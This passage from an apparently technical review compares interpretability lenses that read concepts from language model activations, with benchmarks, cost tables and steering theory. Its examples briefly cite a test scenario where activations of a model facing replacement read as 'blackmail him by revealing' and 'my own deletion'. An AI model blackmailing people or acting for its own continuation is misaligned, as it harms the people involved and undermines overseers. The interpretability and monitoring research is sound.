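Ostrow and colleagues set out to explain what survives the averaging in the J-lens. Let K be the Jacobian for one context c and one lag τ, where the lag is the number of tokens between the edited position and the affected one. For an input direction v of length 1, they factor the size of the average response as

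‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the response Kv over all contexts and lags. It is large if a small change along v grows through the layers and persists at later tokens. The lag coherence ρ_τ measures how much of the response remains after averaging over lags within a context. The context coherence ρ_c measures how much of that remains after averaging over contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1.

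Suppose a direction produces a response that is constant across lags, equal to 2 in three quarters of contexts and −2 in the rest. The average response is then 0.75 · 2 − 0.25 · 2 = 1, so the context coherence is 0.5. A response that alternates in sign from one token to the next has a lag coherence near zero. The J-lens therefore favours features that change slowly and have the same effect everywhere, such as the topic of a document, over features that change with every word.

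These directions are the singular vectors of J, which don't correspond to individual words. A token's J-lens vector is a weighted sum of them. Each direction's weight is its singular value (the size of the average response to it) times the dot product of its output direction with the token's unembedding row. Even a direction with a large singular value has no weight if its output direction is perpendicular to that row.

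None of these factors depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example in which the J-lens selects the same direction whether that direction holds nearly all the variance or almost none. The template lens differs because its formula explicitly contains the variance. If a direction has a strong, consistent effect but hardly varies across the passages, the J-lens keeps it, while the ridge term suppresses it in the template vector.

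To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. They varied how long the variables persisted, how fast they rotated, and how often a separate key reversed the meaning of an observation. The J-lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. The theory also predicted the persistence at which two variables would swap places in this order, with an error of up to about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

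Large models so far provide only indirect support. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, including Qwen3-14B, and found that the average Jacobian differed visibly from the individual ones. This shows that averaging changes the structure, but it doesn't test the three factors. Their definition also starts one token after the edited position, whereas the original J-lens includes that position. The edited position produces the prediction of the next word, which is the part most relevant to template vectors.

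They also propose a variant, the ω-J-lens, which multiplies the response at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. With ω = 0, this is the ordinary average over lags. Other values give more weight to responses that oscillate from token to token. In the toy models, the variant selected variables whose rotation speed matched ω. The variant might isolate syntax and other fast-changing information.

Single-token words have both a template vector and a J-lens vector, so comparing the two can measure the combined effect of all these differences. The comparison should cover word rankings as well as angles. Between the J-lens and the logit lens, Gurnee and colleagues saw the average cosine similarity rise from near zero to about 0.7 over some 20 layers, while the top-ranked words still rarely agreed. At the last layer, a template vector should in theory match the word's unembedding row minus the average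 of its competitors' rows more closely than it matches the row alone. A low similarity to the row alone would therefore not show that Stein's lemma had failed.

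## How can the method be extended to phrases nobody listed in advance?

A template lens can rank only the words and phrases for which someone has collected passages. If an activation represents a concept that isn't on the list, the lens still ranks all the listed entries, with the closest at the top, and nothing in the output shows that the right answer is missing.

Longer lists solve only part of the problem. Gong and colleagues wrote 2,400 multi-hop prompts whose unstated middle step is a concept of two to four tokens, then checked how often a list of frequent dictionary entries contained that concept. A list of 12,800 entries, about the size of the original, contained it for 10.8 per cent of the prompts, and a list of 38,400 contained it for 25.7 per cent. A different list would probably contain more of the concepts, because 38 per cent of them are people, places and organisations, and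 a dictionary includes only some of these. Gong and colleagues also counted only exact matches, not alternative names.

One can keep adding entries, as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* did with 557 phrases, but there are far too many possible phrases to list them all. Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary allows about 4 × 10²¹ sequences of four tokens. Even if only a million phrases were worth including, their passages would cost roughly $39,000 to $52,000 at the rate Gong and colleagues paid.

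### Why the parts do not add up

Adding the vectors of a phrase's tokens would avoid the need for passages but, as explained earlier, the sum is the same for "black hole" and "hole black". Weighting each position differently would fix this but would not supply the phrase's meaning. The combined vector would represent a colour and a cavity, but nothing about gravity unless one of the token vectors already included it. Gurnee and colleagues also tried averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens, which did not improve the J-lens on longer words.

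Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured what a sum leaves out in a related case, that of words in grammatical classes. They averaged a model's representations of a word such as "walk" separately for its uses as a noun and as a verb, then split each average into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the mean over all words and classes, α(i) is what "walk" has in common across its uses, and β(c) is what verbs have in common. The interaction, γ(i, c), is specific to "walk" as a verb, and no sum of a word vector and a class vector can reproduce it. The interaction was present in all six pretrained transformers in the study, and it grew across the layers. Small nonlinear networks trained on artificial languages developed a detectable interaction in 45 per cent of runs even when the language contained none, compared with 5 per cent expected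 by chance. The meaning of "black hole" can't be predicted from its parts, so its interaction should be larger still, though the study did not test phrases.

*The Frame Representation Hypothesis* (EMNLP 2025) represents a word as a sequence of vectors, one for each token, which preserves the order of the tokens. This is useful for comparing words or guiding the text a model generates. But a lens reads one activation at a time, so it needs a single vector for the whole phrase.

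### The oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues' answer is the oracle lens, which writes its own phrases for each activation. It uses two trained networks. The reconstructor takes a phrase and outputs a template vector for it, and the oracle takes an activation and outputs a list of phrases. Combining their description with the summary by Gong and colleagues, the training goes as follows:

1. Train the reconstructor on phrases from the studied model's own replies, with template vectors as the targets.
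2. Run it on a large set of phrases to make a dictionary of vectors, and express sample activations as combinations of a few dictionary entries.
3. Train the oracle to produce those entries' phrases when it receives the activation.
4. Improve the oracle by reinforcement learning. The oracle proposes phrases, the reconstructor turns them into vectors, and the reward depends on how well the vectors rebuild the activation.

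The reconstructor removes the need for hundreds of passages per phrase. Each example in oracle-lens-data, the public dataset described earlier, pairs a short stretch of text with the activation just before it. A network that minimises squared error over many such pairs learns to output the average activation before a given phrase, which is that phrase's word mean. For a phrase the network was rarely or never trained on, it has to generalise from similar phrases, and the resulting vector may be wrong.

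The oracle in the public version, *Oracle Lens*, is a copy of Qwen3.6-27B with a small set of additional trained weights. The software replaces a placeholder in the oracle's prompt with the activation. The prompt also includes an instruction to list a specified number of phrases, each with an exact length in tokens, starting with the most important.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the oracle already sometimes produces, so it needs the supervised training in step 3 as a starting point. *Oracle Lens (AO)*, by the Hugging Face user agu18dec, describes a 600-step reinforcement learning run for Qwen3.6-27B. The oracle makes 64 attempts, and training favours those that score above their average. A penalty keeps the oracle close to its starting behaviour.

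The reward works in whitened coordinates. Let a be the centred and whitened activation, and let d₁ to d_K be the whitened vectors for the K proposed phrases, each scaled to length 1. The program finds the coefficients c₁ to c_K, none of them negative, that minimise

‖a − (c₁d₁ + … + c_K d_K)‖².

The share of variance explained is 1 minus this minimum divided by ‖a‖². Suppose a = (2, 1, 2), and two phrases have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Either phrase alone explains four ninths of the variance. With a coefficient of 1.25 each, they add up to (2, 1, 0) and explain five ninths. The second phrase adds only one ninth because the two vectors overlap, so the oracle explains little more variance by listing near-synonyms.

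On Claude Haiku 4.5, the trained oracle explained an average of 31 per cent of the whitened variance in the assistant's turns of conversations kept out of training. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the best of a million random directions would explain about 0.5 per cent of an activation, and the best ten together about 5 per cent. Haiku's width isn't public, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but 31 per cent is clearly more than a search through random directions would find. Most of the activation remains unexplained. Whitening gives low-variance directions the same weight as high-variance ones, and many of the low-variance directions probably contain noise or bookkeeping that no phrase could describe.

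Gurnee and colleagues' examples list ten phrases of four tokens each. In one prompt, a user describes taking a large dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol). At the first word of the user's follow-up request, before the assistant replied, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!". In the blackmail scenario, where the J-lens gave only "black", the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and" at the word "as" in an email's sign-off. These are selected illustrations, and for two of the nine published examples, the researchers ran the oracle five times and showed the run that explained the most variance.

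At most positions the phrases look like continuations of the text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries they often comment on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one output was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while the model's actual continuations were more like "2 hours ago". The reward is the same at every position, so Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to the activations. That seems a reasonable explanation for what the phrases are about, but less so for why they are in the first person. The reconstructor learned from an assistant's replies, so its nearest phrase for "deletion of the AI" may be one that an assistant would write about itself.

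### Can the oracle make things up?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, had already introduced a pair of networks called a natural language autoencoder. One network describes activations in words, and the other rebuilds the activations from the descriptions. Training them together can produce a private code, in which a false statement helps the second network because that network has learned how the first one uses the statement. The oracle lens uses a reconstructor that can only add up template vectors, and freezes it before reinforcement learning begins. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect fewer invented descriptions but a much less complete reconstruction.

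Freezing the reconstructor doesn't rule out invention altogether, because the oracle could still find odd phrases for which the reconstructor happens to output a useful vector. One could check for this by writing passages for a sample of the oracle's phrases, building template vectors from them in the usual way, and comparing those vectors with the reconstructor's output.

The public oracle lens has been tested once on a practical task. In *What one activation says about a silent bug* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B received faulty code without a question, and the lens read a single activation at the end of each file ten times. A judging model scored whether the lens's phrases gave the bug's consequence, and the evaluators subtracted the score for a matching file without the bug. The difference was 0.17 for the main group of bugs, 0.40 for bugs that cause a crash and zero for "value-class" bugs, which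 presumably make the program return a wrong value. The false-alarm rate on 24 correct files was 0.005. A description of a bug was therefore informative, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that the code was correct.

### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues' own method, Concept Lens, has the studied model complete phrases from their first tokens and then derives a vector for each phrase on the spot. It doesn't require training an oracle or a reconstructor.

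To propose candidate phrases, the program chooses up to 20 possible first tokens from each of three ranges in the J-lens ranking (1–20, 21–50 and 51–100). For each one, it shows the studied model the original text, followed by a statement that a model reading this text will think of a concept beginning with that token. The model then extends the token into a phrase of at most four tokens. The program explores several continuations in parallel, removes duplicates and fragments of longer candidates, and keeps at most 25 phrases per layer. When Gong and colleagues supplied the correct first token, the model completed the intended concept in 89.9 per cent of cases.

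The clue from the lens doesn't always help. One comparison tested this procedure, using the R-lens (a variant of the J-lens designed to work better in early layers), against one where the model proposed concepts from the text alone. The clue brought more of the right concepts into the candidate list in four of five models. In the fifth, Qwen3.6-27B, the list included 43.0 per cent of the right concepts with the clue and 61.7 per cent without it.

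**Deriving a vector.** A candidate may be plausible given the text without being present in the activation, so the next step ignores the original text. The program places the candidate C in a fixed carrier prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. It records the activations at selected positions in the sentence about Paris. The sentence never changes, so differences between these activations must come from the candidate. The vector is a weighted average,

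v_C = α₁(h₁ − b₁) + … + α_T(h_T − b_T),

where h_t is the activation at position t and b_t is the average at that position over 300 single-token calibration words. The weights α_t are larger at positions where, for those words, the centred activations agree better with the J-lens vectors.

A template vector comes from the position just before the phrase in many contexts, while a carrier vector comes from the position just after it in one context. The carrier method takes far less computation, but it depends on the same direction representing both a phrase the model has read and a concept it has inferred.

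**Moving between layers.** The carrier vector belongs to one layer c, while the activation to be read may belong to another layer s. Gong and colleagues look for a vector v_s at layer s that has the same average effect on the final layer as v_C has from layer c. With the averaged Jacobians J_s and J_c, they minimise

‖J_s v_s − J_c v_C‖² + λ‖v_s‖²,

which has the solution

v_s = (J_sᵀJ_s + λI)⁻¹ J_sᵀ J_c v_C.

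As in a template vector, the ridge term λ prevents the solution from needing enormous components to match effects on the final layer that are hard to produce from layer s. An effect along a direction with singular value σ keeps the fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of its size. Gong and colleagues set λ to 1 per cent of the average σ², so a direction with the average σ² keeps 99 per cent of its effect, and one with a hundredth of the average keeps half. The ridge term in their template lens was 0.1 per cent of the average variance. As with template vectors, a few very large values could inflate the average and make λ too large. That doesn't seem to have happened at the layers they checked, where the transfer typically lost less than 0.3 per cent of the effect's squared length.

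To score a phrase, the program multiplies both v_s and the activation by J_s, applies the model's final normalisation and takes the cosine similarity, up to factors that all candidates share. It scores single tokens in the same way from their unembedding rows, so phrases and tokens appear in one ranking.

Because the original text influences the candidates, Gong and colleagues checked that the activation decides between them. They took pairs of prompts with different hidden concepts, pooled the candidates and kept all the vectors fixed. The prompt's own concept beat its partner's in 93 to 99 per cent of cases with the prompt's own activation, depending on the model, and in 1 to 7 per cent with the partner's activation. On their full benchmark, Concept Lens also named the hidden concept more often than their template lens did.

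### Does the carrier vector represent the whole phrase?

Real phrases have no readout direction of their own to compare with a carrier vector, so Gong and colleagues used the 500 split words described earlier, each of which also exists as a single token with a J-lens vector. They put the two fragments of each word into the carrier prompt and checked which of the 500 J-lens vectors was closest to the resulting carrier vector. The closest was the correct one for 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of the words, depending on the model. The first fragment's vector alone succeeded for 29 to 58 per cent. Averaging the two fragments' vectors did little better overall, and did worse in Gemma-3-12B.

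This shows that the model can join fragments into a word and that the carrier vector preserves the result. But all 500 words are common enough to have their own token, and the model has learned them very well, so a rare name is a harder case.

Phrases that share a first token, such as "New Zealand" and "New York", are harder too. Gong and colleagues found 37 such pairs for each model and counted a pair as correct only if both prompts favoured their own concept. The carrier vectors separated 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model, where random choice would separate about nine. In Llama-3.1-8B, the carrier vectors separated 22 pairs and averaging the tokens' vectors separated 18. In Gemma-3-12B, the counts were 26 and 7. The comparison somewhat favours the carrier method, because the researchers chose layers where it gave a clear signal.

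### What each method costs

Gong and colleagues also compared how much compute the three methods take to prepare and use on Qwen3.6-27B. An A100-hour is one hour on one A100 processor.

| | Concept Lens | Template lens | Oracle lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers covered | 52 | 52 | 1 |
| Preparation, A100-hours | 0.05–0.1 | 20–30 | 2,000–4,000 (estimate) |
| Fees for a commercial model | none | $1,500–2,000 | none |
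| Storage, GiB | 5 | 43 | 169 |
| Typical time per readout, seconds | 4.4 | 0.56 | 5.1 |

These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and some of their choices favour it. They ran only part of the public oracle lens's training and extrapolated to the rest. The template figures are for 38,400 concepts, and a list of the original size would need about a third as much preparation. The preparation figures also leave out the J-lens because they treat it as a requirement shared by Concept Lens and the template lens. Concept Lens does need a J-lens or a similar lens, but the template formula doesn't use one. The gaps are still so large that the methods' ranking by preparation is unlikely to change.

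A template readout takes nearly four seconds less than a Concept Lens readout. If each method runs on one processor, this saves enough computing time to make up for the template lens's preparation after about 19,000 to 28,000 readouts. Including the fees makes that number much higher unless several models share the passages. A researcher who inspects a few hundred prompts would therefore save a lot with Concept Lens, while a fixed list would soon be the better choice for a monitor that reads every token of long transcripts, provided the list contains what the monitor is meant to find.

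## How well do the probes name the word a model has in mind?

A template readout misses a concept if the concept isn't on the list or if its vector scores too low. Gurnee and colleagues ran the first tests, which mainly covered the vectors. Gong and colleagues later tested both the list and the vectors on a much larger set of prompts.

### The original tests

In the two examples where the J-lens found only the fragments "black" and "phot", the template lens recovered the full words. Gurnee and colleagues report that it gave "blackmail" at the same layer and position and ranked "photosynthesis" near the top of its list.

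The researchers then used 126 multi-hop prompts whose unstated intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. A readout counted as correct if the intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten entries. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse as concepts got longer. The template lens did about equally well at every length. It did slightly worse than the J-lens on the single-token concepts in this set, but modestly better on a second set of 50 prompts, where every intermediate concept was a single token.

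With samples of this size, those small differences mean little. If a lens succeeds on 40 of 50 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. If the 126 prompts were divided evenly among the four lengths, the interval for a similar success rate at one length would run from about 64 to 91 per cent. The two lenses are therefore roughly equal on single tokens. The template lens could lose some accuracy on longer words, too little to detect with this many prompts, but a fall as steep as the J-lens's is unlikely.

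These results support the assumption behind the method, that a vector built from activations just before the model says a word can also detect that word when it stays unspoken. They don't show how much of the success comes from topic leakage. A lens may be able to rank a word in the top ten out of thousands by detecting a fairly specific topic rather than the exact concept. A stricter test would use pairs of prompts on the same topic with different intermediates, such as Mars and Venus.

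### List and vectors in five open models

Gong and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,200 pairs of unfinished sentences like the one about black holes. The researchers chose the concepts and relations, had a language model write clues to fit them, and reviewed the results. The 2,400 prompts cover 2,113 different concepts.

A method succeeded if it ranked the full concept in its top ten at any layer in a middle band. The researchers had fixed this band beforehand using other text, and it has 26 to 52 layers, depending on the model. The ranking included every token in the model's vocabulary as well as all the concepts, so success by chance was very unlikely.

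On average across the five models, the template lens succeeded on 21.7 per cent of prompts. Concept Lens, which has the model generate candidates for each prompt, reached 36.6 per cent when built on the J-lens and 54.5 per cent when built on the R-lens.

Most of the template lens's failures occurred because the concept was missing from its list. This happened on about 74 of every 100 prompts, and the vectors failed on only another 4. When the concept was on the list, the lens placed it in the top ten 84 per cent of the time on average. Concept Lens did about as well on the concepts it proposed, with 84 per cent for the J-lens version and 89 per cent for the R-lens version, although these were different sets of prompts.

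In another version of the test, the researchers added the right concept to each method's candidates whenever it was missing. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the right concept then reached the top ten. Readers can calculate the figures for listed and added concepts from the published results, because adding missing concepts does not change the results for prompts whose concept was already listed.

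| Model | Template lens, listed concepts | Template lens, added concepts | Template lens, all | Concept Lens (J-lens), all | Concept Lens (R-lens), all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 64 | 67.5 | 91.9 | 95.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86 | 64 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82 | 70 | 73.2 | 98.8 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 85 | 76 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91 | 77 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 81.8 |

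The template lens does worse on added concepts in every model. The list contains the most frequent dictionary entries, so the added concepts are rarer expressions and names. Their vectors may be worse, perhaps because the studied model did not predict the concept at the end of the passages. The model may also fail to infer a rare concept from the clues, in which case no lens could find it. Separate results for Concept Lens on the same added concepts would help distinguish these explanations.

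When the right concept is supplied, the template lens averages 74 per cent and the two versions of Concept Lens average 89 and 90 per cent. Gong and colleagues attribute such differences to the vectors and the scoring, but the right concept also competed with up to 38,400 other concepts in the template lens, many closely related to it, and with at most 25 others in Concept Lens. The single tokens were the same for both. Ranking the same 25 candidates by their template vectors would remove this difference in competition.

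The gap also varies between models. It is at least 24 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B but at most 2.5 in Llama-3.3-70B. The template lens improves steadily with model size here, but five models from three families are too few to establish a trend.

The low overall score matters more for some uses than for others. For someone exploring an unfamiliar transcript, 21.7 per cent is the relevant figure. With a list of about the original size, the probes would succeed on only about 9 per cent of prompts, even if they ranked 84 per cent of the listed concepts correctly. Someone monitoring for a chosen set of concepts can put them all on the list, so the relevant figures are the 64 to 91 per cent for listed and added concepts, though these figures don't measure false alarms.

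### Does the rebuilt lens match the original?

Gong and colleagues computed their template vectors with the original formula but scored them differently. The original method takes the dot product of t_w and the activation h. The rebuilt version passes both through the averaged Jacobian J and the final normalisation, so that concepts and single tokens can share one ranking. Apart from factors that don't change the direction, the score becomes

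t_wᵀ Jᵀ Γ² J h,

where Γ contains the learned gains of the normalisation. In effect, the rebuilt lens replaces the vector t_w with JᵀΓ²J t_w, which can point in a different direction.

This can undo the whitening. Suppose two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the mean difference for a word is (10, 1). Whitening gives the template vector (0.1, 1). If J multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, with gains of 1, the rebuilt score uses (10, 1), which is the unwhitened mean difference. A real Jacobian won't match the covariance this exactly, but later layers may well amplify some of the directions in which activations vary most.

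The change suits Concept Lens better because its carrier vectors are differences between activations, so passing them through J estimates their effect on the output. A template vector, by contrast, is already a set of weights for scoring an activation.

The rebuilt score works reasonably well on the listed concepts. But these results don't show whether the original dot product would do better or worse, and the comparison with Concept Lens may underestimate the template lens. Rescoring the stored activations with t_w · h would settle this, at least for ranking the listed concepts against each other.

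### One layer, and other wordings

The success rates also depend on reading many layers. Gong and colleagues compared Concept Lens with the public oracle lens at a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B, layer 44, on all 2,400 prompts. Each method returned up to ten phrases. The J-lens version of Concept Lens named the right concept on 1.1 per cent of prompts and the R-lens version on 2.8 per cent. The oracle lens mentioned the right concept somewhere in its phrases on 2.2 per cent. When any layer in the band counted, the J-lens version succeeded on 23.1 per cent of prompts and the R-lens version on 40.3 per cent. In this model, most concepts become readable only around layers 50 to 60.

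The researchers did not include the template lens in this comparison. Its 21.9 per cent in the same model also counts a correct word at any layer, so reading only one layer would probably give a lower figure, perhaps a much lower one. Reading ten words at each of 52 layers can produce up to 520 different words, and nothing in the readout shows which one is right.

The success rate also depends on how the prompts are worded. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three other forms, such as a direct question followed by a request for only the answer, and tested the J-lens version of Concept Lens on three models. The lens succeeded on 31 to 43 per cent of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the form, and on 43 to 56 per cent with Gemma-3-12B. With Qwen3-14B, its success rate fell from 31.5 per cent on the main benchmark to between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that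 this model may not consistently form the intermediate concept when asked in these ways. If so, the low score is accurate, and a template lens should find nothing either. But ruling out a failure of the lens would require an independent way to tell whether the concept is present.

Gong and colleagues tested whether a probe tells a researcher more than the text does, using prompts on which the model proposed the right concept when asked directly. They compared two ways of ranking that concept against the vocabulary and the other proposals. The R-lens version of Concept Lens put it in the top ten on 85 to 98 per cent of these prompts. Ranking by the probability that the model gave each phrase, with no access to its activations, did so on 71 to 88 per cent. The activation-based ranking did better in all five models, but by only 2 to 4 points in the three largest. Template readouts need the same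 baseline, because most multi-hop prompts are puzzles whose intermediate concept a reader could work out.

### A replication in Qwen3.6-27B

*Template lens*, the reimplementation by ec75hash, provides small-scale independent evidence. In the 12-word pilot, the correct word ranked first for 31 per cent of held-out passages at the embeddings, 63 per cent at layer 12, 83 per cent at layer 36 and 98 per cent at the last layer.

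ec75hash also compared the lens at layer 60 with a J-lens that Anthropic had fitted for the same model. The table gives the success rates by word length. The template lens had to rank the word first among 12, while the J-lens had to place its first token in the top ten of 248,320.

| Tokens in the word | Number of words | Template lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 67% |
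| 3 | 2 | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 92% | 0% |

The pattern matches the original result, and ec75hash rightly treats that pattern, not the size of the gap, as the finding. But each word has 12 held-out passages, so the last row, which covers only "Tchaikovsky" and "eavesdropping", is based on 24 passages. Unlike the original experiment, this comparison tests only words that are about to appear, not unspoken ones.

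The zero for four-token words is surprising, since the J-lens had to find only the first token. Layer 60 is close to the output of this 64-layer model, so if the model was about to write "Tchaikovsky", the first token of the name should often have ranked highly there. The J-lens may have missed it. Or the model may not have expected either word at the end of these passages, in which case the template lens was recognising their subject. The model's own rank for the first token would show which explanation is right.

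ec75hash also measured the angle between the two kinds of vector for single-token words. The median cosine similarity was 0.115. Random vectors in 5,120 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.014 of zero, so the overlap is real, but the vectors are still far from parallel. ec75hash attributes the difference to the averaging texts, the ridge term and the use of probabilities instead of logits.

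Angles can be misleading, though, because they ignore how much activations vary. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83. For a template vector t and a J-lens vector v, the correlation of their scores is

tᵀΣv / √(tᵀΣt · vᵀΣv).

The release contains everything needed to compute this except the J-lens itself, which is also public.

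The larger panel, with 175 words, is closer to practical use. At layer 60, the correct word ranked in the top ten for 52 per cent of held-out passages, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. ec75hash then applied the probes at every position of prompts that hinted at a concept. All six concepts used for calibration ranked first at the tokens that hinted at them. Four more, "procrastination", "deja vu", "eavesdropping" and "vertigo", scored 10 to 16 standard deviations above their averages on Wikipedia text, although the words never appeared in their prompts.

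Reading only the last four positions before the answer found nothing. ec75hash concludes that one should read where the model infers the concept, not where it writes the answer, and ignore the first position and special tokens. This advice is useful but rests on about ten prompts. Searching every position also increases the chance of false alarms. The example command for the reading software reports any word that scores at least 3.5 standard deviations above its average. If scores were Gaussian, a single word would pass that threshold by chance at about one position in 4,300, so all 175 words would produce about 20 false detections in a 500-token reply. An isolated score of 4 is therefore weak evidence, though scores of 10 or more are well above the threshold.

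The card for the much larger lens in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* gives no accuracy figures.

### Answers that appear too early

Gurnee and colleagues report three problems with the template lens. The first is that its readouts sometimes skip to the answer in early layers.

This makes it hard to infer the order of the model's steps. If "red" appears at an early layer and "Mars" at a later one, a researcher might conclude that the model found the answer before the planet, or that it never used the planet at all. Neither conclusion follows if the early "red" came only from signs that the question asks for a colour.

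The top-ten tests don't measure this problem, because they count a prompt as a success if the intermediate concept, "Mars", ranks tenth, even when the answer, "red", ranks first. Gurnee and colleagues say only that the problem happens sometimes. A simple measure would be the share of prompts on which the answer enters the top ten at an earlier layer than the intermediate concept. Comparing that share with the J-lens's share on the same prompts would show how much of the problem is specific to the template lens.

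### Predicting the next word

The template lens also predicts the next word less reliably than the J-lens at the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At positions where the next word the model produced was on the template list, that word was among the lens's top ten only 67 per cent of the time.

At this layer, the J-lens ranks tokens as the model itself does, because no further layers remain and its averaged Jacobian is a multiple of the identity. No probe could be expected to predict the model's output better. A fairer comparison would be a logistic regression trained on the same passages to choose between the listed words. If it also scored about 67 per cent on the transcripts, the problem would probably be the passages. If it scored much higher, the problem would more likely be the template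 formula or its scoring.

Part of the shortfall probably arises because the scores leave out a term for word frequency, log P(w). If one word is 1,000 times as common as another, this term would give it an advantage of 6.9, enough to outweigh a large difference in the evidence from the activation. The omission has little effect on the passages, because every word has about the same number of them. In real transcripts, a rare word will often outrank a common one because its score is slightly higher. Adding the term would be easy, provided the scores have the scale that the Gaussian model requires.

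### Words that rank high everywhere

The third problem is that a small set of unrelated words ranks high in many transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain why.

The constant offsets described earlier are one possible cause, and a change of text can add to them. Let m be the average activation in the transcripts and μ the average over the passages. The average score of a word in the transcripts is then

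t_w · m = t_w · μ + t_w · (m − μ).

The first term is the offset from the missing centring, and the second comes from the change of text. Template passages are short, unfinished prose, while the transcripts contain formatting, speaker markers and an assistant's typical phrasing, all of which can shift the average activation.

This shift can change a word's score a lot if it lies along a direction in which activations hardly vary across the passages. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along such a direction, and their average is higher by 1, or 10 standard deviations, in the transcripts. If a word's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the activations' coordinate along that direction across the passages, its average rises by 3 of the score's own standard deviations.

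An offset of that size is enough to produce the observed pattern. If the scores of 12,700 words at each position are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a word needs a score of about 3.2 to reach the top ten. A word with no offset does so at 0.08 per cent of positions, while a word with a constant offset of 3 does so at about 44 per cent.

A word could also reach the top ten too often because its scores vary unusually widely. With no offset but twice the usual standard deviation, a word would reach the top ten at about 6 per cent of positions. That is much less than 44 per cent, but in a transcript with hundreds of positions, such a word would almost certainly reach the top ten at least once. The two explanations are therefore hard to distinguish by counting the transcripts in which a word appears, and counting positions would work better.

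The Wikipedia scores in *Template lens* allow a partial test. If offsets are the main cause, the mean scores of the 175 panel words should differ by several standard deviations. If wide variation is the cause, the means should be similar, and a few words should have unusually large standard deviations. The release also includes separate averages for positions just before a forced choice between A and B, which would be unnecessary if a word's average score were the same in every kind of text.

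The offset explanation remains an inference until someone compares these numbers for the words that Gurnee and colleagues deleted. If it is right, the average scores subtracted from each word, as suggested earlier, must come from the same kind of text, because Wikipedia averages would not remove any offset caused by the chat format. Subtraction would also hide a concept that really is active throughout the transcripts, such as "assistant", except where its score rises above its usual level.

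## Can the same vectors change what the model says?

The method uses one set of template vectors for both reading and editing. To steer a model towards a word, a researcher adds a multiple of the word's vector to the activation, giving h + αt_w. To suppress the word, the researcher subtracts a multiple instead. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, edits with template vectors changed the model's answers about as often as edits with J-lens vectors. Gong and colleagues rebuilt the vectors for five open models and found that edits with them rarely worked. In theory, editing could be difficult because a template vector is designed to detect a word, and the best direction for detecting something can be a poor direction for changing it.

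### Detectors and patterns

Stefan Haufe and colleagues set out this distinction in 2014 for brain imaging. Researchers in that field often took the weights of a classifier as a map of where the brain responds to a stimulus. But a sensor can have a large weight only because it helps cancel noise in another sensor. Haufe and colleagues therefore separated the filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from the pattern, which describes how the data change when the signal is present. For a linear detector v and data with covariance Σ, the pattern is proportional to Σv. A template vector without the ridge term is Σ⁻¹δ, so its pattern is

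ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ,

the plain mean difference.

In the earlier example with Σ = diag(100, 1) and δ = (2, 1), the detector was (0.02, 1). Its cosine similarity with the mean difference is 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. Suppose we add just enough of either vector to raise the detector's score by 1.04, the average gap between the two groups. Adding the mean difference moves the activation by (2, 1), which matches the average difference between the groups. Adding the detector moves it by about (0.02, 1.04), which leaves the first coordinate almost unchanged. If later layers use that coordinate, adding the detector will hardly affect them.

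The detector gives the shortest edit for a chosen rise in the score, with a length of 1.04 here against 2.24 for the mean difference. When length is measured after whitening, the mean difference gives the shortest edit, so it takes the activation less far outside its usual range. In the example with correlated coordinates, the groups differed only on the first coordinate, but the detector was proportional to (1, −0.9), so adding it also lowers the second.

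### Directions for measuring and for intervening

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, drew a similar distinction, starting from the model's output layer. They define a concept as a contrast that can change on its own, such as male to female or English to French. If "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" point the same way in the unembedding matrix, their common direction measures gender. The dot product of this direction with the last activation, multiplied by a positive factor, gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

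An intervention direction has to change those odds without changing the odds for unrelated concepts, so it must be perpendicular to the measuring directions of those concepts. Suppose gender has the measuring direction (1, 0) and language has (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the gender score by 1 but also the language score by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the gender score by 0.8 and leaves the language score unchanged.

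Park and colleagues connect the two kinds of direction through a causal inner product, a replacement for the ordinary dot product under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For two measuring directions a and b, their version is

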